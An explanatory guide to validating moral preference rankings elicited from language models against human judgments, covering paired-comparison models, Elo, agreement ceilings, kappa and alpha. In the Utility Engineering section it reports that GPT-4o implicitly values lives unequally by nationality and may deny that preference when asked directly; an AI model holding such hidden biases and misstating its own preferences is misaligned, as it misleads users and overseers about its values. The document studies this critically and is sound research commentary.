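# How to validate moral preference rankings from language models against human judgments

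## What is a moral preference ranking taken from a language model?

A moral preference ranking is a list of acts, people or outcomes ordered from morally best to morally worst. Researchers build these rankings for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model to choose between two items at a time, many hundreds of times, and then find the single order that best fits its choices. Many researchers interpret this order as the model's values. Interest in these rankings has grown because people now bring their quarrels and moral doubts to chatbots, and because a model that acts on someone's behalf may follow whatever priorities its training produced.

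### From one question to a table of choices

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 229 short descriptions of acts, each about one person. They call the test the Moral Composition Arena. One person "gave a homeless person an extra sandwich that they had"; another had drinks with a colleague during work hours without telling the boss. Each prompt presents two such people as Option A and Option B, with the question "Which person is morally better?" and an instruction that the model must choose. Each act is an item, each pair of acts put to the model is a contrast, and a question that allows only the two options, with no tie or refusal, is a forced choice.

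Every answer counts as a win for one item and a loss for the other. The researchers tally these in a table with a row and a column for each item, where each cell holds the number of times the row item beat the column item. With 229 acts there are 26,106 possible pairs, but each model judged only about 1,713, so most cells stay empty. Each act appeared in roughly 15 of the judged pairs. The ranking still puts all 26,106 pairs in order, so the order of more than nine pairs in ten is inferred from answers about other pairs.

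A model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, so some researchers ask it in several ways. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) turned each moral scenario into six questions by using three wordings, each with the two actions in both orders. They sampled repeated answers and averaged them into a probability that the model chooses each action. The table then holds proportions instead of single wins.

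### From choices to ratings

To get from the table to a ranking, researchers give each item a number, its rating, and sort the items by it. The best-known way of finding the ratings is the Bradley-Terry model. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo first published it in 1928 for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

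$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Take three people: one gave away a sandwich, one told a waiter about an unpaid bill, and one enforced a rule. Suppose a model gives these (invented) answers:

| Contrast | Times asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich against bill | 12 | Sandwich 8, bill 4 |
| Bill against rule | 12 | Bill 9, rule 3 |
| Sandwich against rule | 0 | none |

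The sandwich beats the bill at odds of 2 to 1, and the bill beats the rule at 3 to 1. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 reproduce both results, since 6/(6+3) is 8 in 12 and 3/(3+1) is 9 in 12. They also predict the result for the untested pair, in which the sandwich should beat the rule 6 times in 7, or 86%.

Now suppose the researcher also asks about the third pair 14 times, and the sandwich wins only 7. No three strengths can reproduce all three results. The usual procedure, maximum likelihood, finds the strengths that make the whole set of answers most probable, here about 1.67, 1.53 and 1. These imply win rates of 52%, 60% and 63%, while the model's actual rates were 67%, 75% and 50%. The procedure produces a ranking however poorly that ranking describes the choices. Here it puts the sandwich first, even though the fit is wrong about all three pairs.

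The ratings are also relative. Multiplying every strength by ten changes no probability, so the scale has no zero that separates good from bad. A model forced to choose between two people who both acted cruelly must still pick one as "morally better". If an item wins every contrast, the data put no upper limit on its strength. Hamilton and colleagues therefore assume that, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Moral data often break this condition because some acts are so plainly better than others that a model always chooses them.

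Thurstone's model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, starts from a different picture of the noise. Each time someone considers an item, its apparent worth is a fresh draw from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the item with the higher draw wins. That gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

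where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a distance into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve in its place. In practice, Hamilton and colleagues note, the fitted models are usually very similar, so the choice between them rarely decides who comes out on top.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, estimate much the same quantities one game at a time. In the Moral Composition Arena every act starts at 1000. Before each contrast the system computes the expected score of act $i$ from the current ratings,

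$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}},$$

and afterwards it moves the winner up and the loser down by 32 times the gap between result and expectation. When two new acts meet, the winner goes to 1016 and the loser to 984. When an act at 1200 beats an act at 800, a result the formula already put at 91%, the ratings shift by only 3 points; an upset would shift them by 29. Writing $\pi = 10^{R/400}$ turns the Elo formula into the Bradley-Terry formula, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) accordingly treats Elo as a learning algorithm for the Bradley-Terry model. Because Elo handles contrasts in sequence, the final numbers can depend on the order in which they arrive. *SciArena* (2025), an evaluation platform that ranks language models by votes, fits Bradley-Terry to all the votes at once for that reason.

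Zhang and colleagues also averaged the act ratings within the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral judgments under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Authority came first in eight of the ten models and sanctity last in all ten. But their averages across models were 1019 and 972, and by the Elo formula, an item with a 47-point lead wins only about 57% of the time. A ranking alone does not show whether a lead is this small or much larger.

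### The method began with human judgments

Thurstone tried the technique on people's moral opinions in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He listed nineteen offences, from vagrancy and libel to kidnapping and homicide, and paired each with every other. He gave all 171 pairs to 266 students at the University of Chicago, who underlined the more serious offence in each. If two seemed equally bad, they still had to underline one.

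He used how much judges disagreed about two crimes to estimate how far apart the crimes were in seriousness. If 90% of judges call one crime worse than another, the two are further apart than if only 55% do. He converted each vote share (the proportion of people choosing a given item) into a distance on the normal curve and combined the distances into a scale, with vagrancy at zero. Seduction scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562, with standard deviations of 0.438 and 0.613. Putting those numbers into the formula above gives 0.94, which corresponds to 83% of students calling seduction worse. The observed share was 82%. For some other pairs, the prediction was off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or 9.

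Thurstone's formula describes one judge whose impressions vary from occasion to occasion, but he applied it to 266 students who each answered once. He called this "a weak point in the argument" and assumed that opinions vary around a group average in the same way. His scale therefore describes the group and may not match the order that any one student would have given. A ranking fitted to a single language model comes from one respondent, so comparing it with Thurstone's scale compares an individual with a group.

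A ranking can place two items in the opposite order from the one most people choose when they see only those two. In Thurstone's study, 56% of students called homicide more serious than rape when they compared the two directly. Rape still came first on the finished scale, because the scale also uses comparisons of each with the other seventeen offences. Thurstone allowed that the discrepancy might just be due to unreliable data.

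Thurstone claimed to measure only seriousness "as judged", and he wrote that the group's judgments might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

### A ranking read as a model's values

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, makes much larger claims using the same technique. The team assembled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented these in pairs to 23 language models and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The question does not mention morality, so the answers are preferences in a broad sense, and calling them moral preferences requires a further assumption. For most experiments the team ran each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and averaged the results, because a model with no clear preference often picks whichever option is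 labeled A (or, for some models, B). They then fitted Thurstone's model to the results.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models, and the fitted ratings matched larger models' choices more closely. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from this that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

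Their most striking results are exchange rates between lives. The team posed outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a given country, and fitted a curve to the ratings:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Setting the curves for two countries equal shows how many lives in one have the same rating as a given number in the other. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, trades roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it may deny any such preference if asked outright. Because the curves are logarithmic, modest differences in rating become large ratios. If two curves share the same slope $a$, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap of about $2.3a$ between their ratings, and an error of $0.7a$ in that gap would double or halve the rate.

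The February 2025 version of the paper reports no human sample, so it doesn't check this ranking against people's judgments. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the paper's politicians and "citizen assembly" by answering as named politicians or as citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. Six simulated citizens answered each question. After Mazeika and colleagues trained a small language model on the assembly's answers, its agreement with the majority of the simulated citizens rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

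The missing human sample does not undermine the claim that the choices are coherent, since coherence concerns only how a model's answers fit together. Tim, writing on the forum LessWrong, also tested a ranking using only models' answers. He fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to contests among 3,302 values, such as "legal justice" against "experience sharing", and held back a tenth of the contests to see whether the ratings predicted them. The ratings predicted 62.4% of these contests correctly for the worst-fitting model and 88.1% for the best, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a test can show that a ranking captures how a model tends to choose, but not how people would answer the same questions. GPT-4o's answers alone therefore can't show whether its exchange rate of ten to one differs from what a human sample would produce under the same forced choices.

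### Three claims behind "validated against humans"

When someone does bring in people, the phrase "validated against humans" can stand for three different claims.

One possible claim about such a ranking is that it predicts people's choices, meaning that people shown two items tend to pick the one the model rates higher. To test this, researchers need people from a named population to answer the same question the model answered about the same pairs. The pairs must represent the full set that the ranking covers, including close calls, and researchers must not select them for how well the model is likely to do. People don't need a consistent ranking of their own. Even if their answers are divided or circular, researchers can count how often those answers agree with the model's ranking.

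A stronger claim is that the ranking reproduces a human ranking. To test this, researchers need enough human choices to fit human ratings of the same items, and they must then compare the two rankings from top to bottom. The claim also assumes that the human choices form a ranking that people share to a reasonable degree, which needs evidence too. A model's ranking can predict the majority's choice on a pair and still order that pair differently from the human ranking. In Thurstone's data, 56% of the students placed homicide above rape, but the scale built from their answers placed rape higher.

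The third claim is that the ranking is morally correct, meaning that the person it places higher really is the better one. Testing this claim requires treating the human reference, which is whatever human choices or ranking the model is compared with, as ground truth about what is right. Choice data record only what a sample of people said, so using them this way requires a further premise, for instance that these people judge reliably on questions of this kind. Support for that premise has to come at least partly from moral argument. Suppose a survey found that people, forced to choose, also traded American lives for Japanese ones at ten to one. GPT-4o's exchange rate would then predict human choices and reproduce the human scale, but anyone who holds that all lives count equally would have the same objection to the model's rate and the human one.

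## What can agreement on a few chosen comparisons show?

Zhang and colleagues ran two separate human checks for the Moral Composition Arena. Three annotators checked the labels on the acts, and 25 participants chose between people who had each done two things. Each check tests at most a small part of the claim that the models' ranking matches human judgment, though either could be cited as proof of it.

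### How the study combines acts

Ranking single acts was only the first stage of the study. Its main question is how a model judges someone who has done two things, perhaps one good and one bad. To build such people, the team had a language model label every act on a five-level scale:

- +2: exceptional virtue, such as running into a burning building to save a stranger
- +1: a small good deed, such as returning a lost wallet
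- 0: no clear moral weight
- −1: ordinary wrongdoing, such as punching a friend in an argument
- −2: grave wrongdoing, such as poisoning a neighbor's dog

They then took one act at each level except 0 for each of the five moral concerns, which makes 20 acts. A profile combines two acts from different concerns. The five concerns form 10 pairs, and each pair allows 16 combinations of levels, which gives 160 profiles. Each of the ten models judged 1,200 contrasts between profiles, and the same Elo procedure used for single acts converted these choices into ratings. Across both stages, the models made 29,134 choices.

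A profile's rating followed the summed ratings of its two acts fairly closely, with an average correlation of 0.85. But when the sum was 100 points higher, the profile's rating was only about 86 points higher on average, where plain addition would give 100. The same procedure gave 97 points for an artificial judge that always added exactly, so the procedure explains only a small part of the shortfall.

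The most important finding here is the extremity premium, the higher rating that models gave to profiles combining a +2 act with a −1 act than to profiles with two +1 acts. For example, a rescuer might have pulled a stranger and an infant from a burning car (+2) but also had drinks during work hours without telling the boss (−1), while a rule-keeper enforced a rule (+1) and gave a homeless person a spare sandwich (+1). Across the ten models, profiles of the rescuer's type averaged 1098.4 and those of the rule-keeper's type averaged 1063.4, a premium of 35 points. The summed act ratings of the two groups were almost identical (2119.0 and 2120.1), so the models were not simply rewarding stronger acts. The premium is small, since a 35-point lead under the Elo formula means winning about 55% of the time.

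### Validating the labels

The premium depends on the labels, because they determine which profiles count as +2 with −1 and which as +1 with +1. *Every Act Has Its Price*, a version of the paper, describes how three annotators checked the labels in the first human study. They saw the text of 69 acts and the five-level scale, but not the language model's labels or any ratings. They agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their median label matched the language model's for 60 of the 69 acts and was one level away for the other nine.

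These results support the study's materials by showing that people read the acts much as the labels describe them. But the annotators never compared two profiles. An annotator could agree that the rescue is a +2 and the drinks a −1 and still think the rule-keeper is the better person. The labels also don't order acts within a level, while the ranking puts every act above or below every other.

A wrong label can still distort a finding. The sanctity act at level +1 is a healthcare worker who volunteers to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic. By the study's definitions, this looks closer to +2, and the act appears in four of the ten profiles with two +1 acts. Moving it up a level would change that group's average rating and the close match in summed act ratings that the premium depends on. Label checks are meant to catch such problems, but even perfect labels would not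 show whether people order the profiles as the models do.

### Ten contrasts and 25 people

In the second human study, 25 people chose between profiles in ten contrasts that Zhang and colleagues had selected before the analysis. Five were strength contrasts, in which the models rated the acts in one profile as clearly stronger. The other five were extremity contrasts, which compared a profile with acts rated +2 and −1 to a profile with two acts rated +1. The model winner in each contrast was the profile with the higher average rating across the ten models.

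| Family | Choices for the model winner | Agreement rate | Lowest and highest contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 114 of 125 | 91.2% | 21 and 24 of 25 |
| Extremity | 78 of 125 | 62.4% | 14 and 18 of 25 |
| Overall | 192 of 250 | 76.8% | 14 and 24 of 25 |

The majority sided with the model winner on all ten contrasts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. On one extremity contrast the vote was 14 to 11, so two people changing their minds would have reversed it. The reported 95% interval for the extremity family, 48.8% to 76.0%, also includes an even split.

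The strength contrasts produced large majorities partly because some of them were very easy. In the published example, one person is a judge in a corrupt system who keeps ruling according to law despite death threats and has also pulled a stranger and an infant from a burning vehicle. The other enforced a rule and gave away a sandwich. People with almost any moral outlook would favor the judge. Agreement on a contrast like this is evidence against a random or reversed ranking, but it doesn't help distinguish between sensible ones.

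The overall figure of 76.8% depends on using five contrasts of each kind. If the models, the participants, and the agreement within each family were the same, eight strength contrasts and two extremity contrasts would have given 85.4%, while two strength contrasts and eight extremity contrasts would have given 68.2%. The two family figures are therefore more informative than the total.

It is also not entirely clear what the participants were asked. *Every Act Has Its Price* describes both the models and the people as deciding which of two people a self-driving car should save, but the question in the prompt quoted in the previous section is which person is morally better. The human counts are the same in both versions of the paper. The wording could matter, because one of the 20 acts belongs to "a child who is making fun of their sibling", and many people would save a child without thinking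 the child morally better than an adult. Citing the 76.8% as agreement about moral worth therefore requires knowing which question the participants saw.

### What the chosen contrasts test well

A few chosen comparisons can be a good test of a hypothesis stated in advance. Here the hypothesis is that people, like the models, prefer a record with one heroic act and one wrong act to a record with two small good deeds. It could have failed, because the wrong act might have put people off and led most of them to choose the two good deeds. The researchers also fixed the comparisons before the analysis, so they could not keep only the favorable ones. People leaned modestly in the predicted direction.

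That lean does not show that people have an extremity premium. The models' premium is the preference that remains when two profiles have equal summed ratings for their single acts. Those ratings came from the models, and nobody measured how the participants valued the same acts. Suppose a participant gives the rescue 100 points, the sandwich and the enforced rule 10 points each, and the drinks −5. The rescuer then totals 95 (rescue and drinks) and the rule-keeper 20 (sandwich and rule), so this participant would agree with the models' choice without having any premium. To test for a human premium, researchers would need to have people rate the single acts, then choose between profiles whose ratings add up to the same total.

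Zhang and colleagues describe the second study as a small reference check and state that it does not validate the ranking of the 160 profiles.

### What they leave untested

The 160 profiles form 12,720 possible pairs, and the analysis covered ten of them, fewer than one in a thousand. Twenty profiles combine +2 with −1 and ten have two acts at +1, so 200 extremity contrasts were possible, of which the study used five. According to *Every Act Has Its Price*, the questionnaire also contained 30 other contrasts from the same pool, but the analysis left them out.

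The researchers chose these ten contrasts by type and by the gap in ratings, which is a bigger problem than the small number. The agreement rate on them could be far from the rate across all pairs, and more participants would not bring it closer. Ten contrasts drawn at random would give a rough estimate of agreement across all pairs, and drawing more would improve the estimate.

Agreement on a few chosen comparisons can be very misleading. In an invented example, a model ranks ten items, A to J, in a top tier of three, a middle tier of four and a bottom tier of three. People agree with the model on every item's tier but reverse its order within each tier.

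| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's order | A, B, C | D, E, F, G | H, I, J |
| People's order | C, B, A | G, F, E, D | J, I, H |

Ten items form 45 pairs. People agree with the model on all 33 pairs that cross tiers (12 between top and middle, 9 between top and bottom, and 12 between middle and bottom) and disagree with it on all 12 pairs within a tier (3 in the top, 6 in the middle, and 3 in the bottom).

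A researcher who wants clear contrasts will tend to pick items from different tiers. In all 33 such pairs, most people would prefer the item the model ranks higher, so any ten of them would show majority agreement with the model in every pair. Adding a thousand participants would not change this result. But the model's top item ranks only third among people, and its fourth ranks seventh. About 97% of the time, a random draw of ten of the 45 pairs would include at least one that people and the model order differently.

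Something close to this happened in research on automatic summaries. Programs such as ROUGE score a computer-written summary by how much wording it shares with a human-written one, and researchers judge these programs by whether they rank summarization systems as people do. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked at 25 systems whose ROUGE scores clustered into low, medium and high groups about 5 points apart. The standard test gave ROUGE credit for ordering "easy" pairs from different groups. But researchers mostly use ROUGE to compare a new system with a recent one, and they report an average improvement of about half a point. For pairs that close, Deutsch and colleagues estimated a near-zero correlation between ROUGE and human judgment.

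Similarly, in machine translation, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that outliers often led to "falsely confident conclusions" about how well an automatic score tracks human judgment.

### How much do close pairs matter?

One could reasonably object that the model in the invented case got the important part right, since a ranking that puts every item in the correct tier is useful even if the order within tiers is poor. Brocai and Becker (2026) defend a version of this view in *Pair Difficulty Matters* for language models that rank texts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a surprising answer is stronger evidence against a ranking when the ranking places the two items further apart. With a gap of 35 Elo points, the higher item is only 1.2 times as likely to win as the lower one, but with a gap of 400 points it is ten times as likely.

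In a simulation, every artificial judge agreed with people on exactly 60% of comparisons, and the judges differed only in which comparisons they got wrong. Judges with more errors on pairs far apart in the human ranking produced rankings that matched it much less well.

Their tests on real models had similar results. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, compared 200 school texts for readability, seeing each pair twice with the order swapped. It gave the same verdict both times for only 22% of pairs. The figure was 9% for the closest quarter of pairs and 46% for the most distant quarter. Its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the one built from teachers' judgments. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model that gave the same verdict both times for 78% of pairs, reached 0.69.

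The strength contrasts are more useful than their easiness suggests, because errors on far-apart pairs would damage a ranking badly. Participants rarely disagreed with the models on five such pairs. People also disagree among themselves about close pairs, which limits how much any ranking could agree with human judgments on those pairs. A few easy contrasts may be enough if the only aim is to check that a model ranks heroic rescue above petty rule-keeping.

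But researchers often use moral rankings to make claims about small gaps. The extremity premium is 35 points, and the gap between authority and sanctity in the single-act ratings is 47. Easy contrasts provide almost no evidence about differences of that size. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as models improve and tasks get harder.

### The case for choosing contrasts

Testing a few chosen contrasts takes far fewer answers than testing every pair. With 25 people each, the ten contrasts needed 250 answers, while all 200 possible extremity contrasts would need 5,000 and all 12,720 pairs would need 318,000.

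Chosen comparisons can also focus on cases where theories make different predictions, which random pairs may fail to do. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared how well nine language models predicted people's sense of how likely a sentence is. It asked 100 English speakers which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. With randomly paired sentences from Reddit, the models mostly rated the same sentence as more likely, and the test found no significant differences between them.

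The team then searched for pairs of sentences on which two models disagreed. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more likely than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while a model called ELECTRA rated them the other way round. All ten people who saw this pair chose the sentence about rust. Across many such pairs, the models differed clearly in how well they matched people's choices. GPT-2 and a model called RoBERTa did best overall, although GPT-2 failed on the rust example, and a simple model based on counts of two-word sequences did worst.

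The same approach would suit moral rankings. The ten models in the Moral Composition Arena rated the 160 profiles very similarly, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.94. Random pairs of profiles would therefore rarely show which model is closest to people. A researcher with that question would do better to ask participants about profiles that the models order differently. The extremity contrasts follow the same logic, since adding the models' act ratings predicts roughly a tie and the premium predicts a winner. The strength contrasts don't, because nearly every theory predicts the same answer.

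This kind of selection makes the agreement rate harder to interpret. When Golan and colleagues altered sentences word by word to make the models disagree more sharply, the weakest models matched people's choices less than half the time, although they had done about as well as the best models on the random pairs. The low scores are good evidence about which models are further from human judgments, but they do not estimate how often those models would match people on ordinary sentences.

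## Which measure of agreement should be used, and how high can it go?

On the ten contrasts in the Moral Composition Arena, the models' ranking matched 76.8% of individual human choices and all ten human majorities. Both figures come from the same 250 answers, and a reader can't interpret either without knowing how much the participants agreed with each other.

### Individual choices, majorities and pairs of people

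The agreement rate, here 76.8%, is the chance that a randomly chosen participant, on a randomly chosen contrast, picked the model winner.

Agreement with the majority is the share of contrasts on which the model winner is also the item most people chose. It ignores the size of each majority. Suppose the models had ranked one of the ten contrasts the other way. Agreement with the majority would be nine out of ten whichever contrast it was, although going against 24 people out of 25 is a much worse failure than going against 14. The agreement rate would fall from 76.8% to 75.6% if the contrast was the one with a 14 to 11 vote, but to 67.6% if it was the one with a 24 to 1 vote.

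Agreement between two people involves no model. If $k$ of $n$ people choose one item and the rest choose the other, the chance that two different people, drawn at random, gave the same answer is

$$\frac{k(k-1) + (n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If 25 participants vote 18 to 7, the probability that two of them chosen at random agree is (18 × 17 + 7 × 6) / (25 × 24) = 0.58. For a vote of 14 to 11 it is 0.49, slightly below one half because nobody can be paired with themselves. These are the highest and lowest values that Zhang and colleagues report for the five extremity contrasts. The average is 0.52, so two participants agreed on these contrasts about as often as they would have by choosing at random.

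The model winner matched 62.4% of the choices on the same contrasts, so the models agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. Picking the more popular item is enough to produce this result. If a proportion $p$ of a large group chooses that item, it matches a random person's choice with probability $p$. Two random people's choices match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is lower unless the group is unanimous or evenly split. When $p$ is 0.62, these probabilities are 62% and 53%.

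### The agreement ceiling

A ranking gives one answer to each contrast, and everyone who chose the other item counts against it. The best it can do on a contrast is to match the larger group. The agreement ceiling, the highest agreement rate that any fixed set of answers could reach, is therefore the average majority vote share. For $m$ contrasts with $n$ people each, and $k_c$ people choosing one of the two items in contrast $c$,

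$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} \frac{\max(k_c,\; n-k_c)}{n}.$$

The majorities on the ten contrasts were 23, 21, 24, 23 and 23 for the strength family and 15, 14, 18, 15 and 16 for the extremity family. They add up to 192 of 250 choices, so the ceiling is 76.8%, which is exactly what the models' ranking scored. The ranking also reached the ceiling within each family. On the extremity contrasts, no ranking could have matched more than 62.4% of these participants' choices. The other 37.6% came from participants who disagreed with the majority, so the shortfall reflects disagreement among people rather than model error.

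Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove a closely related result in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. When a model's score is the share of people it matches, the best possible model always gives the majority's answer.

Agreement rates from different sets of questions are hard to compare without knowing the ceiling for each set. A model that scores 62% where the ceiling is 62% has done as well as possible, while one that scores 80% where the ceiling is 95% has disagreed with sizeable majorities on some questions.

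A ceiling calculated from a small sample tends to be too high, because chance alone can produce a majority. If a population were evenly split on a question, the larger group in a random sample of 25 people would still average 58% of the sample. A model's answer, fixed before the vote, would match 50% on average, so the model would appear to fall eight points short of the ceiling even though the population has no majority view. The extremity ceiling of 62.4% is only 4.4 points above that 58%.

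A ranking can also have a lower ceiling than separate answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Separate answers can match all three majorities and score 60%. A ranking must contradict at least one of them, so its best score is (60 + 60 + 40) / 3, or about 53%. This didn't affect the ten contrasts, since the models' ranking matched every majority.

### Cohen's kappa

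Someone who answered every contrast by flipping a coin would match people half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sides answered independently, each with its own overall frequency of each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

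In a forced choice between Option A and Option B, chance agreement $p_e$ is one half if the model winner is Option A in half the contrasts, however often people choose A. The formula then reduces to $\kappa = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the agreement rate, so the 76.8% agreement rate gives a kappa of 0.54. Since 76.8% is also the ceiling, 0.54 is the highest possible kappa on these contrasts, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for disagreement among people.

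Kappa can change a lot when one answer dominates. Suppose a researcher always lists the model's preferred item as Option A. The model then answers A every time and people answer A 76.8% of the time, so the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 76.8%. Kappa falls from 0.54 to 0, even though nobody has changed their mind. Randomizing which item comes first usually avoids this problem.

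Yes-or-no questions have no sides to randomize. In an invented example, a model and a person each judge 100 acts, and each calls 95 wrong and 5 acceptable. They both call 91 acts wrong and 1 acceptable, and they disagree on the other 8. They agree on 92% of the acts, but $p_e$ is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. The low kappa is informative here because the model accepted only one of the five acts that the person accepted, and a model that called every act wrong would have agreed with the person 95% of the time.

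### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa compares two sets of answers. Krippendorff's alpha works for a whole panel, including one in which some people skip some items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is how often two answers to the same item differ, and $D_e$ is how often they would differ if all the answers were shuffled across items. On the ten contrasts, two participants disagreed 32.3% of the time. If the model winner appears equally often on each side, shuffled answers would disagree about half the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.36. The strength contrasts alone give about 0.67 and the extremity contrasts about 0.04.

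Alpha also depends on how the researcher codes the answers. Recording each answer as "model winner" or "other", instead of A or B, lowers the overall alpha from 0.36 to 0.10, because 77% of the answers then have the same label, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

For ordered labels, alpha can give less weight to small disagreements than to large ones. In Zhang and colleagues' label check of all 229 acts, two annotators chose the same moral concern for 92.1% of acts and the same level for 88.8%, but alpha was higher for the levels (0.948) than for the concerns (0.895). A −1 against a −2 counts as a small disagreement on the ordered scale, while any two different concerns count as a full disagreement. Neither alpha is comparable with the 0.36 from the forced choices, because labeling acts is a different task.

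### Does the model agree with people as well as another person would?

Calderon and colleagues propose a test that compares the model with individual people instead of with a perfect score. Their alternative annotator test leaves each person out of the panel in turn. For every item, it finds the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the left-out person. The model earns a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person earns a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's, so both earn one when the shares are equal. Averaging the points over all items gives an advantage probability for the model, $\rho^f_j$, and one for the left-out person $j$, $\rho^h_j$. A significance test then checks whether the data support

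$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon.$$

Because a model costs less than a person, the allowance $\varepsilon$ lets it pass even when it is slightly worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 when the people are crowd-workers and 0.2 when they are experts. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people after a correction for running many tests.

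On the contrast that split 14 to 11, a left-out person who voted with the 11 matches 10 of the other 24 participants, while the model winner matches 14. A left-out person who voted with the 14 matches 13 of the other 24, and so does the model winner. The model earns a point in both cases, because a tie counts. Since the models sided with the majority on all ten contrasts, their advantage probability is 1, the maximum, against every participant, while the participants' own figures average 0.768.

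That result does not count as passing the test, because it comes from ten hand-picked contrasts. Calderon and colleagues advise using 50 to 100 randomly sampled items, and their standard significance test needs at least 30.

A model can pass the test on a task where its raw agreement is low and fail on one where it is higher. When crowd-workers identified how two words were related, choosing from 16 possible answers, GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of items but passed. When experts compared two chatbot conversations, it matched the majority on 68% of items but won against none of the experts. These scores have to be judged against how often two people agreed with each other, which was 33% of the time on the word task and 66% on the conversation task.

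The original test needs the same people to answer all the items, which is impractical for a ranking with thousands of pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human answers to each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel. It repeats this over many random redraws of the items. The model passes if any loss of agreement is reliably smaller than a margin, by default a tenth of the human disagreement $1 - \alpha$.

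One of their 20 datasets, Scruples, contains people's ethical judgments of real-life anecdotes. The human panels had an alpha of 0.38. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.45, and replacing one person with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, lowered it to 0.08. Across all the datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations when prompted to reason step by step.

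Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because the margin grows with human disagreement. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The five extremity contrasts have an alpha of about 0.04, so they would not qualify. Pooling them with the strength contrasts would raise alpha to 0.36 and hide their low agreement.

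Both tests reward a model for agreeing with the majority, so a model can do well while representing the minority badly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one of them also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. In their stricter version of the test, a model also fails if it makes the panel less consistent, or much more consistent, than people are. That version is relevant to the extremity contrasts, where all ten models rated the same profile higher every time, while two people agreed only about half the time.

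### Ties

Many studies allow ties, and how a researcher treats them can change the result by more than ten percentage points. One example is *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), a study of whether safety training makes chatbots less helpful in some languages than in others. A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of two responses was more helpful. To check its judgments, three native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each judged roughly 100 pairs in their own language, answering A, B or tie.

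With ties included, kappa between the model and the native speaker was 0.657 in English, 0.627 in Korean and 0.646 in Chinese. When Yoon and colleagues kept only the pairs where both had picked a winner, agreement was 93.0%, 87.8% and 89.6%.

Part of that gap comes from comparing kappa with a percentage. Counting a tie as a third answer, the raw agreement was about 77% in each language. The rest comes from the pairs that drop out. Adding up the counts for the three languages gives 292 pairs:

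| Model and native speaker | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Picked the same winner | 178 |
| Picked opposite winners | 20 |
| Both called a tie | 47 |
| Only one called a tie | 47 |

These counts support at least three agreement rates. Treating a tie as a third answer gives 225 of 292, or 77%. Giving half credit when only one side called a tie gives 85%. Dropping every pair with a tie gives 178 of 198, or 90%, but discards almost a third of the pairs, all of which at least one side found too close to call.

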